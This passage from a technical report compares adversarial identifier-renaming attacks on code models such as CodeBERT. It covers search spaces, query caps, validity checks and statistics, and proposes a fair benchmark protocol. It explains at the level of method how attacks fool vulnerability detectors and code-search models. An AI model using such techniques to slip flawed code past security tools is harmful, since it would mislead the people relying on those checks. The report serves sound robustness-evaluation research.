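BeamAttack builds its candidate pool in nearly the same way as ALERT, but regenerates it after each renaming, so the two pools diverge as the program changes. Du and colleagues found that, on clone pairs from a programming contest, BeamAttack succeeded on 11.84% against CodeBERT with 4,702 calls, and ALERT on 6.85% with 4,009. This lead is some evidence that BeamAttack's search is better, but the two attacks had no common cap on calls, so part of the lead could come from the additional calls.

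Zhang and colleagues compared RNNS with two searches designed for English text, and gave all three the same search space. One was particle swarm optimization (PSO), which HogVul also uses. The other, from *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021), uses locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) to reduce the number of queries. LSH sorts altered texts into buckets so that similar ones usually land together. The attacker sends the victim model one text from each bucket and assumes the others would have had about the same effect.

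The victims were CodeBERT models:

| Task | RNNS | PSO | LSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18%, 588 calls | 63.63%, 3,945 calls | 26.62%, 322 calls |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39%, 1,030 calls | 52.29%, 4,350 calls | 19.26%, 459 calls |
| Java problem classification | 75.12%, 816 calls | 47.30%, 5,076 calls | 31.58%, 397 calls |

RNNS beat PSO on both measures in all three cases. Because both chose from the same candidate names, this is direct evidence that RNNS searches this pool better. The comparison with LSH is less simple because LSH made about half as many queries as RNNS. If the averages include failed attacks, RNNS needed fewer queries per success (roughly 850 to 1,400, against 1,200 to 2,400 for LSH). It is unclear which would succeed more often if both were limited to 300 queries.

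LSH did much better on text than on code. Maheshwary and colleagues report that on text it made 75% fewer calls than earlier attacks on average and lost less than 2% in success rate. On code it trailed RNNS by 43 to 54 points, even in a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the altered programs were unevenly spread over the buckets.

### Five search algorithms in three search spaces

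Yoo and colleagues came much closer to a full control in their 2020 study of attacks on English text. They tested five search algorithms, one of them with several ways of ranking words, in three search spaces. Each search space combined a source of replacement words with rules on which ones to allow. The sources were words with similar vectors, WordNet (a dictionary that groups synonyms) and HowNet (a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units). In all three spaces, a new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, and the altered text had to stay above a similarity threshold of 0.9.

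The original genetic algorithm and PSO could combine two altered texts into one that broke the rules, so Yoo and colleagues added a check after each combination. Without it, these two algorithms would have searched a larger space than the others.

The attacks targeted classifiers built on BERT, a general language network, and on the LSTM, an older type of network. The table gives results for the BERT classifier that labels Yelp reviews positive or negative, with the average number of calls in brackets. The averages cover only successful attacks.

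| Search algorithm | Similar vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by masking each word | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Greedy search without ranking | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
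| Beam search, 8 versions kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| PSO | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Greedy search's success rate rose from 39.5% to 93.2% when only the search space changed. Changing the algorithm within one space had a much smaller effect. The worst search in the HowNet space, which replaced words in random order, succeeded far more often than PSO, the best search in the space of similar vectors. If these two results had appeared in separate papers, the random search would have looked like a major advance over PSO.

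The order of the algorithms also changed between search spaces, though less dramatically. PWWS ranks words by multiplying the effect of masking a word by the effect of its best replacement. Greedy search beat PWWS by 4 to 5 points in the similar-vector and WordNet spaces but trailed it by 1.9 points in HowNet. The genetic algorithm beat ranking by masking in two spaces but lost to it in HowNet. Comparing algorithms in one shared search space is therefore fair for that space, but the winner may lose in another.

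PSO had the highest success rate in the table in all three search spaces. Across the 15 combinations of victim, dataset and search space, it needed 6.3 times as many calls as beam search on average (10.8 times if one extreme case is included), and its success rate was only 1.2 points higher. Most of PSO's advantage came from the long Yelp reviews. On short movie reviews and sentence pairs, the two algorithms were usually within a point of each other.

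Maheshwary and colleagues found similar effects when they compared their attack with four earlier ones, using each earlier attack's search space. They attacked a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Their attack succeeded on 56.1% of inputs in the space designed for PSO, 81.9% in the genetic algorithm's, 86.2% in TextFooler's and 95.1% in PWWS's. The PWWS space had the loosest rules, requiring only that the new word be the same part of speech as the original.

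The PSO search space took its replacement words from HowNet, which produced the highest success rates in Yoo and colleagues' study but the lowest here. The two studies used different datasets and similarity rules, so naming the source of the replacement words is not enough to describe a search space.

### When the success-query curves cross

Yoo and colleagues also plotted success rates under a range of caps, up to 20,000 calls per Yelp review and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On Yelp and movie reviews, the algorithms that rank words did best at small caps, but greedy search and beam search overtook them as the cap grew. A researcher would therefore recommend ranking after testing only at 200 calls but beam search after testing only at 20,000.

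The crossing follows from how the algorithms use their calls. An algorithm that ranks the words once tries each word's replacements a single time. Greedy search without a ranking tries the replacements for all remaining words before every change, and beam search does this for several versions of the text at once. These two searches often find better combinations but need many more calls.

Ranking words also uses model calls before the first replacement, so replacing words in random order did better at the very smallest call limits. Ranking by masking overtook it at slightly higher limits. On the short sentence pairs, ranking did not help enough to make up for its initial calls, and other algorithms used their calls more efficiently.

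Later studies of text attacks gave more evidence that success curves cross. Maheshwary and colleagues varied the cap from 0 to 2,500 calls and gave every attack the PWWS search space. At 1,000 calls, their attack fooled the victims on at least 200 more of 500 film reviews than the best rival. Without a cap, PWWS was slightly more successful against the BERT victim, at 97.5% to 96.4% on a sample of 1,000 reviews. The curves must therefore cross above 1,000 calls, unless the difference in samples explains the small final gap. Their attack also uses a separately trained model to score the words, and calls to that model are not counted as queries.

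Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested *BufferSearch* under six query caps for each dataset, from 30 to 750 for short movie reviews and from 100 to 2,500 for longer ones. BufferSearch records how much each replacement word lowered the victim model's confidence when it was tried in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, it uses a statistical test to skip replacements unlikely to help. It succeeded several times as often as TextFooler and PWWS at the lowest caps, and the gap closed as the caps rose.

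With no cap, TextFooler was slightly ahead. The BERT victim classified 90.4% of movie reviews correctly before the attacks, 9.5% after TextFooler and 10.5% after BufferSearch, which gives success rates of 89.5% and 88.4%. TextFooler averaged 145 calls and BufferSearch 86. If Lv and colleagues had reported only the final success rates, their attack would have looked marginally worse than the older TextFooler, although it was much better at small budgets.

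BufferSearch builds its initial synonym list in much the same way as TextFooler, so most of its advantage probably comes from choosing among similar words more efficiently. It does this by shrinking the list, which makes the line between the candidate pool and the search less clear. It helps to separate the candidates the rules allow from those the attacker tries. RNNS similarly tests only a small part of its large pool.

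### What may not carry over from text to code

The text studies are good evidence that search spaces and query caps can decide the outcome of a comparison, but their rankings of algorithms are weaker evidence of how those algorithms would rank on code.

The same name usually occurs many times in a program, and an attacker has to change every occurrence. Renaming a variable that occurs nine times changes nine places, whereas each replacement in Yoo and colleagues' experiments changed one word. A single renaming can therefore have a much larger effect on the victim model.

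The constraints also have different effects in text and code. In text, a replacement word that is too far from the original can change the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. Loosening the constraints may raise the success rate by counting answers that are no longer wrong. In code, any legal, unused name keeps the program compiling and behaving as before, however far it is from the old one. For vulnerability or clone detection, an attacker can therefore choose from an almost unlimited set of names without changing the correct label. Zhang and colleagues give the size of this set as one reason PSO did poorly on code. They also argue that code is usually longer, and that renaming a variable affects the meaning of code less than replacing a word affects the meaning of a sentence.

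The crossing points may also differ for code, because the relevant length is the number of different names, which is often small. With ten names and 30 candidates for each, a search that ranks the names once makes at most about 310 calls, while a greedy search without ranking makes at most 1,650, about five times as many. For a text of 150 words with ten replacements each, the maximums are 1,650 calls with ranking and about 113,000 without, a ratio of almost 70. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short inputs, so their advice may also suit many functions that have many lines but few names.

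Some attacks on code use many calls up front, which would matter at small caps. On a program with ten variables, RNNS would use 160 calls on ranking alone, so its success rate on such programs would be zero under a cap of 150. MHM does no ranking and could test several batches of names within that cap. MHM may therefore be the better attack for a tester limited to 150 calls per program, despite RNNS's higher final success rates.

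## Checks on validity, running time and chance

Two attacks that choose from the same names under the same query cap can still differ in ways that the success rate and query count don't measure. Some successes may be programs that a compiler would reject or a reviewer would find odd. An attack may do most of its computing outside the victim model. On a small test set, a lead of several points may be due to chance.

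### Programs that do not parse

Jha and Reddy asked three annotators to check the syntax of programs that CodeAttack had altered. The annotators accepted 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76.19% of the Python programs. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the two attacks designed for English text, did worse.

CodeAttack's rules allow changes that break a program. A replacement may contain one operator more or one fewer than the original, and Jha and Reddy count brackets and semicolons as operators. A missing bracket usually stops a program from compiling, so the altered program no longer has any behaviour to preserve. Jha and Reddy compare such changes to typos, which makes sense for studying how a model reads code as text.

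Correct syntax is also a weak requirement. In one of the paper's C# examples, CodeAttack changed the parameter type `byte` to `bytes`. A parser accepts this because `bytes` could be the name of a type, but a compiler would reject it unless the project defined that type. So the share of programs that compile is probably lower than the share the annotators accepted.

The sample was also small. Jha and Reddy describe 60 programs for each attack, but 76.19% is 16 out of 21 and doesn't match any whole number out of 60, so the 60 programs were probably split across the three languages, about 20 each. If so, 70% is 14 programs out of 20, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

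### Removing the invalid successes

CodeAttack succeeded on 89.3% of inputs against a CodeT5 model that translates C# to Java. If 70% of those successes were valid, the rate would drop to 62.5%. A 70% estimate from a sample of 20 programs is uncertain enough that the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 76%. The correction can be much larger for an attack that isn't constrained by the rules of code, such as the English-text attack whose success rate dropped from 92.5% to 10.3% in the experiments that introduced MHM.

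Multiplying an attack's success rate by the percentage of its successes that are valid gives the share of inputs for which it returned a valid success. This share can be lower than the rate the attack would have reached with a validity check built into its search, because the attack stops at its first success, even an invalid one, though it might have found a valid one later.

Suppose an invented attack has a cap of 500 calls on each of 100 programs. It succeeds on 80 of them after 50 calls each, but 24 of the successes are invalid. If the attacker rejected those 24 and kept searching, the attack might find valid versions of ten after 200 calls each and use all 500 calls on the other 14:

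| Validity check | Success rate | AMQ | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 140 | 175 |
| After the attack | 56% | 140 | 250 |
| During the search | 66% | 218 | 330 |

The results without a check are not enough to calculate the last row. Someone has to run the attack again.

For the same reason, a reader cannot convert success rates from two papers with different checks to a common standard. CodeAttack's 70% comes from people reading a few programs for syntax errors. Other researchers check each edit automatically or run the altered program. A program that passes the syntax check may fail the other two, and a reader can't tell how often from the published percentages. Applying one check to both papers' saved programs would still only give the equivalent of the middle row.

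### Checking and running STRIKE's programs

During STRIKE's search, Duan and colleagues discarded rewrites that did not parse. After the search, a program had to pass the automatic checks mentioned earlier to count as a success. These checks have separate rules for each kind of edit. For example, inserted lines may not call functions or assign to existing variables, and reordering must keep dependent statements in their original order.

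| Kind of edit | Passed | Failed | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting inert lines | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Rewriting control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming identifiers | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

If a program contained all four kinds of edit and the checks were independent, it would pass them all about 89% of the time. But after the checks, STRIKE's success rate against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection was still 98.88%, so most of the successful programs probably contained fewer kinds of edit.

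These rules do not prove that a program behaves as before, so the execution test for vulnerability detection is stronger evidence. Before running the altered versions, Duan and colleagues ran each original three times and kept only cases with a consistent result. Altered harmless functions had to finish normally with the same output as the original, and altered vulnerable functions had to trigger the same category of failure, such as the same kind of memory error.

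| Victim | Functions with a usable result | Behaviour preserved | Success rate before this check | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1,538 of 1,742 | 98.61% | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 1,571 of 1,782 | 98.78% | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 1,526 of 1,738 | 98.39% | 97.83% | 96.35% |

The success rate fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points, so changes in behaviour explain very little of STRIKE's success on these functions. STRIKE also succeeded on about 99% of the 204 CodeBERT functions that the researchers could not check this way (calculated from their published rates), so those functions were no harder to attack. Whether the edits preserved those functions' behaviour is unknown.

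The test is stricter for harmless functions than for vulnerable ones, because a vulnerable function could compute something different and still crash in the same way. The researchers could not run the code for clone detection and summarization, because most of it is isolated functions. They also did not report execution results for ALERT or CODA, so it is unclear how much the same check would have lowered those attacks' success rates.

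### Whether the new names look natural

Yang and colleagues asked four programmers to score altered versions of 100 short C functions from 1 to 5, based on how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. The paper's introduction gives average scores of 3.95 for ALERT's names and 2.18 for MHM's, but the results section gives 1.86 for MHM, with no explanation for the difference. Either way, MHM scored about two points lower than ALERT.

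The programmers also rated a version of MHM that used ALERT's candidate names, and it scored only slightly below ALERT. The names therefore looked natural mainly because of the candidate pool rather than the search.

The functions in this study were not typical, because Yang and colleagues chose them from 196 that had at most 200 tokens, that all three attacks had broken, and in which all three had renamed at least one variable in common. The ratings don't cover functions that only MHM could break, where its names may have been even stranger. An average rating also can't be used to correct a success rate, because a tester who accepts only names rated 4 or higher needs to know how many successes meet that standard.

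Du and colleagues used four automatic measures of naturalness and found that stronger attacks generally produced less natural code. MHM and WIR-Random, which had the highest success rates, made the largest changes and produced code least similar to the original. ALERT did best on three of the measures and ACCENT on the fourth.

Two of those measures, the shares of identifiers and of all tokens that the attack changed, may exaggerate the trade-off. On the Java version of Juliet, ALERT succeeded on about four functions, and the published share of changed identifiers is 0.05%. Each success requires at least one new name, so if the figure covered only successes, those functions would need around 2,000 identifiers each. The figure probably also covers programs on which the attack failed and changed nothing. If so, an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher change rate even if it changes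 no more names per success.

The other two measures, edit distance and similarity between vector representations, do not seem to have this problem, and ALERT and ACCENT also did better on them on average. But the similarity scores are all close to 1. BeamAttack averaged 0.9871 and ALERT 0.9861, and it is unclear whether a reader would notice the difference.

STRIKE is a possible exception to the trade-off. Duan and colleagues had 12 programmers rate 330 pairs of original and altered code. STRIKE had the highest success rate on every task, yet it scored high on naturalness and about as well as ALERT and BeamAttack on similarity. Agreement among the raters was 0.679, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They saw only ten examples for each combination of attack, task and victim, so the study could easily have missed occasional bad rewrites.

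### Running time and the query count

In Du and colleagues' experiments, StyleTransfer made far fewer queries than MHM but took more than three times as long. The table gives averages over their nine victims. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Attack | Queries | Minutes | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1,614 | 4.39 | 0.16 |
| ALERT | 1,946 | 4.31 | 0.13 |
| WIR-Random | 213 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
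| ACCENT | 160 | 2.75 | 1.03 |
| StyleTransfer | 446 | 14.72 | 1.98 |

Du and colleagues explain that StyleTransfer spends much of its time transforming code. ACCENT is also slow for its number of queries, perhaps because it has to find the names closest to each identifier.

Yang and colleagues inferred from ALERT's lower query count that it was faster than MHM, since queries took most of the time in their experiments. The inference is reasonable for these two attacks because they take about the same time per query in the table. The same reasoning fails for ACCENT and WIR-Random, since ACCENT made 25% fewer queries than WIR-Random but took five times as long.

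Whether ACCENT or WIR-Random is faster also depends on the victim model. ACCENT would match the running time of WIR-Random only if each call took about 2.5 seconds longer than in these experiments, because the model was larger or on a remote server. The task also affects the time per query. MHM averaged 0.07 seconds per query when CodeGPT classified code for vulnerabilities and 0.66 seconds when it wrote summaries, since generating a sentence takes more computation than choosing a label.

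Ranking attacks by running time instead of query count can change their order. For clone detection with CodeBERT, ACCENT needed 910 queries per successful attack and MHM needed 4,000. If the running times are averages over all attacked programs, as the query counts are, ACCENT took about 14 minutes per success and MHM about 12.

Running times depend on the hardware and on how many programs the researchers process at once. Jha and Reddy sent programs to the victim model in batches of 256, which saves time but does not change the number of programs the model evaluates. Running times can therefore be compared within one experiment but rarely between papers.

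### Computing outside the victim model

AMQ leaves out work that can be substantial when an attack uses a language model to suggest names or rewrites. Du and colleagues attacked CodeGPT on clone pairs from a programming contest and found that BeamAttack and ALERT made almost the same number of victim queries (3,148 and 3,170), but BeamAttack took 5.73 minutes and ALERT took 2.77. BeamAttack was probably slower because it regenerates its candidate names after each renaming.

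STRIKE uses a much larger model for its rewrites. Duan and colleagues report an average of 5.4 requests to it per program for clone detection, 3.7 for vulnerability detection and 4.2 for summarization. Each request produces ten rewrites of one block of code, so a clone-detection program takes about 54 rewrites, and the attack keeps at most half of them. Their running times include generating these rewrites. Switching from OpenChat-3.5, which ran on their own machine, to GPT-5-nano barely changed the number of queries to the CodeBERT vulnerability detector but increased the running time by about 30%.

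An attacker can also use a transfer attack, doing nearly all the work on a model they control, called a surrogate, before trying the altered program on the victim model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, did this against models that rank code by how well it matches a written query. They renamed identifiers in irrelevant code to make it appear to match. Their surrogate was CodeT5+, a small open model whose gradients they could use.

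The transfer attack made about 1,000 calls to the commercial model Voyage-code-3 for 1,000 pairs of queries and programs, while CodeAttack, adapted to the same task, made 10.8 million. The transfer attack also raised the similarity score by an average of 28 points out of 100, compared with 5 for CodeAttack.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort because the transfer attack's call count leaves out its calculations on CodeT5+. When Wang and colleagues used the same surrogate to attack another model, 1,000 pairs took 47 minutes on one graphics processor, so the work for Voyage-code-3 was probably similar. That is still modest. DAMP, an attack that used that other model's own gradients, took 81 minutes and raised the similarity score by less.

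CodeAttack's average of 10,800 calls per pair is also far above the 21 to 315 that Jha and Reddy report in their main results. The adapted version had a different goal, raising similarity, which can almost always rise a little more, so the search may have had no natural stopping point. The 10.8 million calls are therefore weak evidence of how many CodeAttack needs on the tasks it was designed for.

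A tester who pays for each call still has good reason to use a transfer attack. But an AMQ of 1 does not mean the attack took a ten-thousandth of the effort, and the attacker needs a surrogate similar enough to the victim for the changes to carry over.

### How much chance can move a success rate

ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on authorship attribution was 35.78%, or 39 of 109 files, a count recovered earlier from the percentage. Another set of files by the same kind of programmers would have given a somewhat different rate. For a success rate *p* on *n* programs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

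*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 39 out of 109, this gives 35.8% plus or minus 9.0 points, or roughly 27% to 45%. The larger test sets in Yang and colleagues' paper give much narrower intervals for ALERT against CodeBERT:

| Task | Eligible inputs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 109 | 35.78% | ±9.0 points |
| Vulnerability detection | About 1,740 | 53.62% | ±2.3 points |
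| Clone detection | About 3,880 | 27.79% | ±1.4 points |

Halving the interval requires four times as many programs. The authorship interval may be too narrow even at 9 points, because the formula assumes independent files and several come from the same programmers.

A published "±" may show how much individual results vary, not the uncertainty in their average. Wang and colleagues report a similarity gain of 28.03 ± 8.29, where 8.29 is the standard deviation across pairs. The uncertainty in the average is only about half a point, because the average covers 1,000 pairs.

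### Comparing attacks on the same programs

Unlike two separate confidence intervals, a paired test accounts for both attacks having been run on the same programs. For successes and failures, a standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the programs where exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, each would succeed on about half of these programs.

On the same 109 files, ALERT succeeded on 39 and MHM, using ALERT's candidate names, succeeded on 21. Yang and colleagues did not publish the results for each file, so the overlap between these successes could range from complete to none. If ALERT broke every file that MHM broke and 18 more, the gap would almost never arise by chance. If the attacks had no successes in common, ALERT won 39 to 21 on the 60 files where they differed, and equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.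 ALERT's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck in either case, even with so few files.

The same reasoning can show that a lead is too small to support a firm conclusion. In the RNNS experiments on authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, RNNS succeeded on 82 of 102 files and MHM on 77. The evidence for RNNS would be strongest if it broke every file MHM did and five more. Even then, if the two attacks were equally good, all five extra files would go to the same attack about 6% of the time. Any other overlap would be weaker evidence, so the lead does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

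Duan and colleagues' permutation tests, described earlier, are also paired. Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack and ALERT with the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated programs and so usually makes a real difference harder to detect. BeamAttack was significantly better in 78 of their 126 tests. They do not mention correcting for the number of tests, but only about six would have been significant by chance if the attacks were equal, so chance does not explain the overall pattern.

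With thousands of programs, a test can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter in practice. Du and colleagues found that code altered to fool CodeGPT was significantly less similar to the original than code altered to fool the other two models, but the average similarity was 0.9701 for CodeGPT and 0.9716 and 0.9715 for the others.

### Repeated runs and retrained victims

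Many of these attacks make random choices, so a second run on the same programs can give a different result. Yang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both included two such attacks, MHM and ALERT, in their studies. Each group reports one set of results and mentions neither repeated runs nor random seeds, the numbers that make random choices repeatable. Jha and Reddy also report single figures, but CodeAttack searches in a fixed order, so repeating it should matter less.

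Duan and colleagues averaged three runs, and the CODA and HogVul evaluations each used ten. Averaging reduces the effect of the attack's random choices but does not enlarge the test set. Running ALERT on the same 109 files a hundred times would give a precise success rate for those files, but the uncertainty about other programs would still be about 9 percentage points.

Repeated runs and larger test sets do not account for the randomness in training the victim. ALERT's success rates against the two CodeT5 clone detectors compared earlier differ by about ten times the 1.4-point margin for a test set of that size, so a narrow interval for one victim's result can give false confidence about the result for another.

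## What a fair common protocol would require

Readers cannot correct most of these comparisons from the published averages, so researchers would have to agree on the conditions before running the attacks. None of the comparisons described so far meets all the conditions below, but most of the conditions have a precedent in research on code, text or images.

### Access, victims and programs

A protocol should first specify whether the attacker receives the victim model's final answer, its probabilities or its weights. An attack that learns more from each call will usually need fewer calls, even if its search is no better. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks on image classifiers and treated label-only and score-based attacks as separate groups. The best attack was CISA in the label-only group and MCG in the score-based group. MCG also uses a surrogate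 model, so a protocol should specify which auxiliary models an attack may use.

The label "black-box" doesn't specify precisely enough what an attack can access. Yang, He and colleagues describe HogVul as black-box, but they also say it finds sensitive places in a program through "masking-based gradient analysis". Their pseudocode masks tokens and measures the effect on the model, which would require only calls to the model, but computing a real gradient would require the model's weights. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by running every attack through the same software interface, which would return only the permitted outputs.

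The second condition is to publish the victim's weights with a hash, the checksum described earlier, so that two different models with the same name aren't mistaken for one. The release should also include the tokenizer and the input limit. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so an attack that inserts lines near the top of a long function can push a flaw past that limit. With a longer limit, the same attack might fail. The protocol should also include several fine-tuning runs of each victim, because one set of weights can be unusually easy or hard for a particular attack.

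Third, researchers should publish one list of eligible programs for each victim and score every attack on the whole list. If an attack has nothing to change in a program, they should count that as a failure and log the reason. Readers could then exclude such programs for all attacks. For summarization, the list depends on the exact BLEU formula, including its smoothing, so the protocol has to specify the formula too.

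Every attack also needs to be tested on the same victims. In a supplementary comparison, Yang, He and colleagues report average success rates on Devign of 92.22% for HogVul and 90.31% for SLODA, a 2025 attack that changes whole statements. HogVul's average covers three victims, but SLODA's covers only two because it has no result for CodeT5, the easiest victim for HogVul. On the two victims they share, HogVul averages 89.70%, slightly below SLODA. The same table copies results for ITGen and GraphCodeAttack from the papers that introduced them, so those attacks may have been tested on different weights and programs.

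### One pool and one validity checker

All the search algorithms should choose from the same candidate names and rewrites, since a larger pool can raise the success rate more than a better search. TextAttack, a software package for attacks on English text, has separate modules for the search algorithm, the changes it may make and the constraints on those changes. Yoo and colleagues used it to vary the search algorithm and kept everything else the same. Zheng and colleagues divided each query-based attack on images into four parts: choosing a starting point, querying the model, proposing a change and deciding whether to keep it. A benchmark for attacks on code models could separate the parts in a similar way.

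The candidate pool should be a saved file that lists the permitted names for each identifier and the permitted rewrites for each block of code. This is especially important when a language model generates the candidates. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-4 may produce slightly different adversarial programs if someone repeats the experiment. Saving its output removes that source of variation from the comparison.

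The same validity checker should run inside every attack's search and reject invalid candidates before they reach the victim model, so that no attack stops at an invalid success. The checker should at least parse or compile the program, and run any tests that exist. Automatic checks can miss strange but legal code, so people should also inspect a random sample. In the authorship study, one researcher checked 370 programs for instructions that GPT-4 had not followed, unrequested changes, and implausible or unreadable code. A random sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

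### Every call, up to one high cap

A counter between the attack and the victim should record every program the victim evaluates. That includes the original program, the placeholder versions used for ranking, every item in a batch and every call in a failed attack. This would settle doubts like the one about CodeAttack, whose reported query averages seem too low to include its ranking calls. If one attack caches the victim's answers to avoid sending the same program twice, the others should too. Otherwise the query counts would partly reflect how carefully each attack was coded.

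Every attack should have the same high query cap on each program, and the paper should publish the full curve of success rate against queries instead of a single average. The curve also shows whether the cap was high enough, because a curve still rising at the cap means more queries would probably produce more successes.

A cap on each program is different from a limit on the total number of calls. Yang, He and colleagues tested the second approach on Devign by giving ALERT, DIP and HogVul equal total budgets. Attacks that made fewer calls per program got through more programs:

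| Total calls | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.85% of 21 programs | 58.00% of 25 | 85.65% of 69 |
| 10,000 | 63.33% of 30 | 63.65% of 41 | 85.36% of 142 |
| 30,000 | 66.05% of 76 | 70.74% of 135 | 88.18% of 436 |

ALERT is ahead of DIP at the smallest budget and behind at the largest. But the 95% margins of error at 5,000 calls are about 20 points for both attacks, so the change in order could easily be due to chance. The attacks were also tested on different numbers of programs. In the main Devign experiment, ALERT beat DIP by an average of 25 points, so the programs in this smaller test may not have been typical.

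The test is useful to someone who can make 30,000 calls in total and wants to break as many programs as possible. The percentages work out to about 384 successes for HogVul, 95 for DIP and 50 for ALERT. They don't show which attack would do best with 100 calls per program, because a total budget doesn't limit how many calls an attack can use on each one.

### Random search as a baseline

Random search picks a complete set of changes from the shared pool, sends the changed program to the victim model and repeats until it succeeds or reaches the query cap. It needs only labels and doesn't use the results of earlier calls. If a new search algorithm barely beats it, most of the attack's success probably comes from the pool.

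Suppose a fraction *f* of all the permitted versions of a program would fool the victim. The probability that random search succeeds within *Q* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*Q*

If 1% of the versions in the pool work, random search has a 63% chance of success within 100 calls. If 0.1% work, the chance is 10% at 100 calls and 86% at 2,000. A high random-search curve therefore means the pool contains many successful versions, which leaves less room for a cleverer algorithm to improve on random search.

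In attacks on text models, a better search can raise the success rate only slightly. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT model that judges how two short sentences relate, replacing words with others that have similar vectors. Changing words in random order succeeded on 18.3% of inputs, with an average of five model calls per success. Ranking words by masking raised this to 19.3% with 22 calls, and particle swarm optimization reached 20.1% with 1,248. The random-order attack still used the model's probabilities to choose each replacement, so a fully random search might have done worse.

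Random search should also get the same number of calls as the attacks it is compared with. *Acoda* (2026), a study of code obfuscation meant to stop language models from analysing programs, found that a genetic algorithm did better than random selection from the same set of changes. If the random baseline produced only one version of each program while the genetic algorithm tested many, some of that advantage came from the extra attempts.

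### Costs, repeated runs and logs

A fair protocol would report queries per success beside the success rate at each cap. Researchers who test optimization algorithms use a similar ratio, the expected running time, which divides all the evaluations in successful and failed runs by the number of successes. For a randomized algorithm on one problem, it estimates how many evaluations the algorithm would need if restarted until it succeeded. This doesn't hold for a set of programs, because restarting may never help on a program with no successful version in the pool.

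Papers should also state the formula. Yang, He and colleagues say their ASR-per-query measure divides by the average queries per successful attack, but their formula divides by the average queries per attack. The two averages differ whenever some attacks fail.

Running time and computation outside the victim model need their own columns, because combining them with victim calls would require an arbitrary conversion rate. *XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants that includes identifier renaming, is a good example of such reporting. Its final experiments took 17.22 GPU-days for fine-tuning, 20.65 for code generation and vulnerability injection, and 14.21 for attacks on code-reasoning tasks. The researchers estimate that reruns and development brought the total to two or three times that amount.

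Researchers should run randomized attacks with several published seeds. They can then average each program's results over the seeds and compare attacks on the same programs, as Duan and colleagues did.

The most useful release is a log with one row for each combination of program, attack, victim and seed. Each row should record the number of calls, the outcome, why the search stopped, the validity result, the running time and any auxiliary computation. The victim's initial confidence is also worth including. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from a classifier's decision boundary took more queries to attack, and recording confidence would let readers check whether the same is true of code.

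### An example with two caps

Suppose a researcher tests two invented attacks, Quick and Thorough, on the same 200 eligible functions. Quick ranks the identifiers once and tries each candidate a single time. Thorough keeps several partly renamed versions and explores combinations of names. Both use the same pool and have a cap of 2,000 calls per function, as does random search. The log contains these results, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple:

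| Attack | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 after 40 calls, 20 after 80, 10 after 300 | 110, out of candidates after 400 calls |
| Thorough | 20 after 80 calls, 40 after 400, 60 after 1,000 | 80, stopped at 2,000 calls |
| Random search | 30 after 50 calls, 20 after 500, 20 after 1,500 | 130, stopped at 2,000 calls |

A typical paper would report that Quick succeeded on 45% of functions with an average of 255 calls, and Thorough on 60% with 1,188. It should print the results at several caps instead:

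| Cap | Attack | Success rate, with 95% margin | AMQ | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quick | 40% ± 6.8 | 80 | 200 |
| 100 | Thorough | 10% ± 4.2 | 98 | 980 |
| 100 | Random search | 15% ± 4.9 | 93 | 617 |
| 500 | Quick | 45% ± 6.9 | 255 | 567 |
| 500 | Thorough | 30% ± 6.4 | 438 | 1,460 |
| 500 | Random search | 25% ± 6.0 | 433 | 1,730 |
| 2,000 | Quick | 45% ± 6.9 | 255 | 567 |
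| 2,000 | Thorough | 60% ± 6.8 | 1,188 | 1,980 |
| 2,000 | Random search | 35% ± 6.6 | 1,508 | 4,307 |

Quick does much better than Thorough at 100 calls, but Thorough overtakes it at 1,000. At the smallest cap, Thorough succeeds on fewer functions than random search because it uses most of its calls preparing for later steps. These differences would not be visible from the two final averages.

Quick uses fewer queries per success than Thorough at every cap, even though Thorough breaks 30 more functions by the end. Quick is better for a tester who wants a few examples of errors, but Thorough is better for one who wants to know how many functions are vulnerable and can make the extra queries.

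A second table should explain how the searches ended. Here the running times assume 0.12 seconds per call and no other computation:

| At a cap of 2,000 | Quick | Thorough | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median calls | Not reached | 1,000 | Not reached |
| Failures that ran out of candidates | 110 | 0 | 0 |
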